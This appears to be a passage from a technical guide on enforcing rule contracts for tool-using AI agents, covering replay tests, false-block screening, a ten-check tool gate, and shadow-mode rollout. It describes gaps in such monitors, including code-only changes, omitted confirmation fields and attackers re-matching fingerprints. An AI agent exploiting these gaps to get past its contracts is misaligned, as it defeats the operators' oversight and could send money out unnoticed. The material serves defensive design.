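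A static check for conflicts between policies is more conclusive when it finds a conflict than when it finds none. *Sort-Stratified Semantics for Temporal Conflict Detection in ODRL Policies* (2026) describes such a check for ODRL, a language for data-use permissions. The paper proves that when the check finds a conflict between two policies, no run can comply with both. If the check finds none, a run may still break one of them, for example by exceeding a usage cap.

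Tests can find some of the errors that logic misses. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based checker, warns that a deterministic verdict can still be wrong. It recommends scenarios written by someone other than the rules' author, tests that exercise every rule, and mutation tests. In a mutation test, the developer deliberately breaks a rule, perhaps by changing `<= 30 days` to `< 30 days`, and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, no test covers a customer who reports damage on day 30.

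### Replaying old sessions

Recorded sessions can reveal both kinds of error. Unsafe runs that a contract library misses point to rules that are missing or too weak, and good runs that it would have blocked point to rules that are too strict.

ContrAgent's replay on SOPBench mainly exposed missing rules. The library caught about 75% of the unsafe runs. Correcting its most influential predicate added only 0.3 points, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to rules the library lacks.

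The same library reached 98% safety in the live test, but the two percentages have different denominators. The replay counts only runs in which the agent did something forbidden. The live test counts every forbidden task, including the 32% on which the agent behaved safely even without rules.

That explains only part of the gap. If the contracts had stopped violations in the other 68% of live tasks at the replay's rate for the same model, 54.7%, safety would have been about 69%. It was 98%, so the contracts must have stopped nearly all the violations. The most likely reason is still that the live agent didn't know the rules and broke the obvious ones. If a team also puts its rules in the prompt, the violations left for its monitor to catch will probably be subtler, so 98% is probably too optimistic for that team.

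Yu and colleagues look for overly strict rules by replaying their rules over successful runs of an agent without enforcement. They flag any combination of rule and tool that would have refused at least 90% of the calls. During development, this exposed one combination that refused 95.9%. The same rule refused no calls to another tool, so they detached it from the first tool and kept it on the second.

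The 90% threshold is lenient, because a rule that refuses half of all legitimate calls would pass. In the two evaluation domains, the worst combination refused five of the agent's only six calls to one tool (83.3%). Some refusals are correct, because a successful run may still have broken the policy along the way, as the τ²-bench studies found. Yu and colleagues therefore describe the replay as a screening test rather than a certificate.

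### When a tool changes after approval

A correct contract can become wrong without anyone editing it. Suppose the payment team changes `amount` in `issue_refund` from dollars to cents. Both are numbers, so the argument schema stays the same, but the approval gate for amounts above 100 now stops a refund of $1.01.

Gupta (2026), in *ToolContractGate*, ties each contract to a particular version of a tool. The contract stores a fingerprint of the document that describes the tool's interface, computed so that any edit to the document changes it. For each call, the gate runs ten checks:

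| Check | The gate objects if | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | no contract exists under the given name | block |
| Version | the contract doesn't permit the requested version | block |
| Tool name | the contract belongs to a different tool | block |
| Permissions | the caller lacks a required permission | block |
| Arguments | they don't fit the schema | block |
| Fingerprint | the interface document no longer matched at startup | block |
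| Side effects | the call declares stronger effects than the contract allows | block |
| Confirmation | the contract requires it and the call reports none | block |
| Size | the request is too large | allow with a warning |
| Audit class | the call declares a less sensitive class than the contract | hold for review |

If several checks object, the most severe response applies. The gate only returns a decision, and the surrounding software has to carry it out.

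Gupta tested the gate on 45 constructed cases. The gate allowed all ten safe cases and flagged all 35 unsafe ones. It blocked 29 of those, sent three for review and gave three a warning, which would still let the call go ahead. Checking only the arguments caught eight of the 35. These results show that the ten checks work as designed, but no live agent took part, and none of the cases had a mismatched fingerprint, which Gupta tested separately. With only ten safe cases, the true rate of false blocks could be as high as about 26%.

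The gate compares fingerprints only at startup, so it doesn't detect later edits to the document until it restarts. More seriously, the fingerprint covers the document, not the running tool. If the payment team switches to cents and updates the document, the gate blocks refunds after the next restart, but if the team changes only the code, every check passes. Some checks also depend on what the caller declares. For example, the gate doesn't count an omitted confirmation field as missing confirmation.

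### Who may change a contract

An agent must not be able to edit its own contract, and whoever controls the tool shouldn't be able to either. Gupta points out that an attacker who can change both the interface document and the stored fingerprint can make them match again. The shop should therefore let the payment team edit the document but give someone else control of the fingerprint. The settings that turn off individual checks need the same protection, but Gupta's experimental version doesn't verify who sends them.

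For the refund rules, the manager responsible for the policy should approve each rule's meaning, and a developer who didn't write the code should review it. Each edit gets a new version number, which the framework records in the trace so people can find which rule blocked a customer.

Before such a gate is used in production, Gupta recommends replaying real, authorised traces with independently reviewed labels and then running the gate in shadow mode, where it makes and records every decision but lets every call through. The shop can then count how many refunds the new contract would have blocked, and how many requests its managers would have had to review, without turning away a customer.

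Shadow mode provides no protection, so the old version should keep enforcing its rules while the new one runs beside it. The log also doesn't record how the agent would have reacted to a refusal, so after the first call that the new version would have blocked, the rest of the session may differ from what would happen with blocking on.

Running both versions side by side also makes edits easier to review. If the new version blocks a call that the old one allows, the likely result is a delayed or lost refund, and customers will complain. A manager should check every call that only the new version allows before that version takes over, because those calls may send money out of the shop without anyone noticing.
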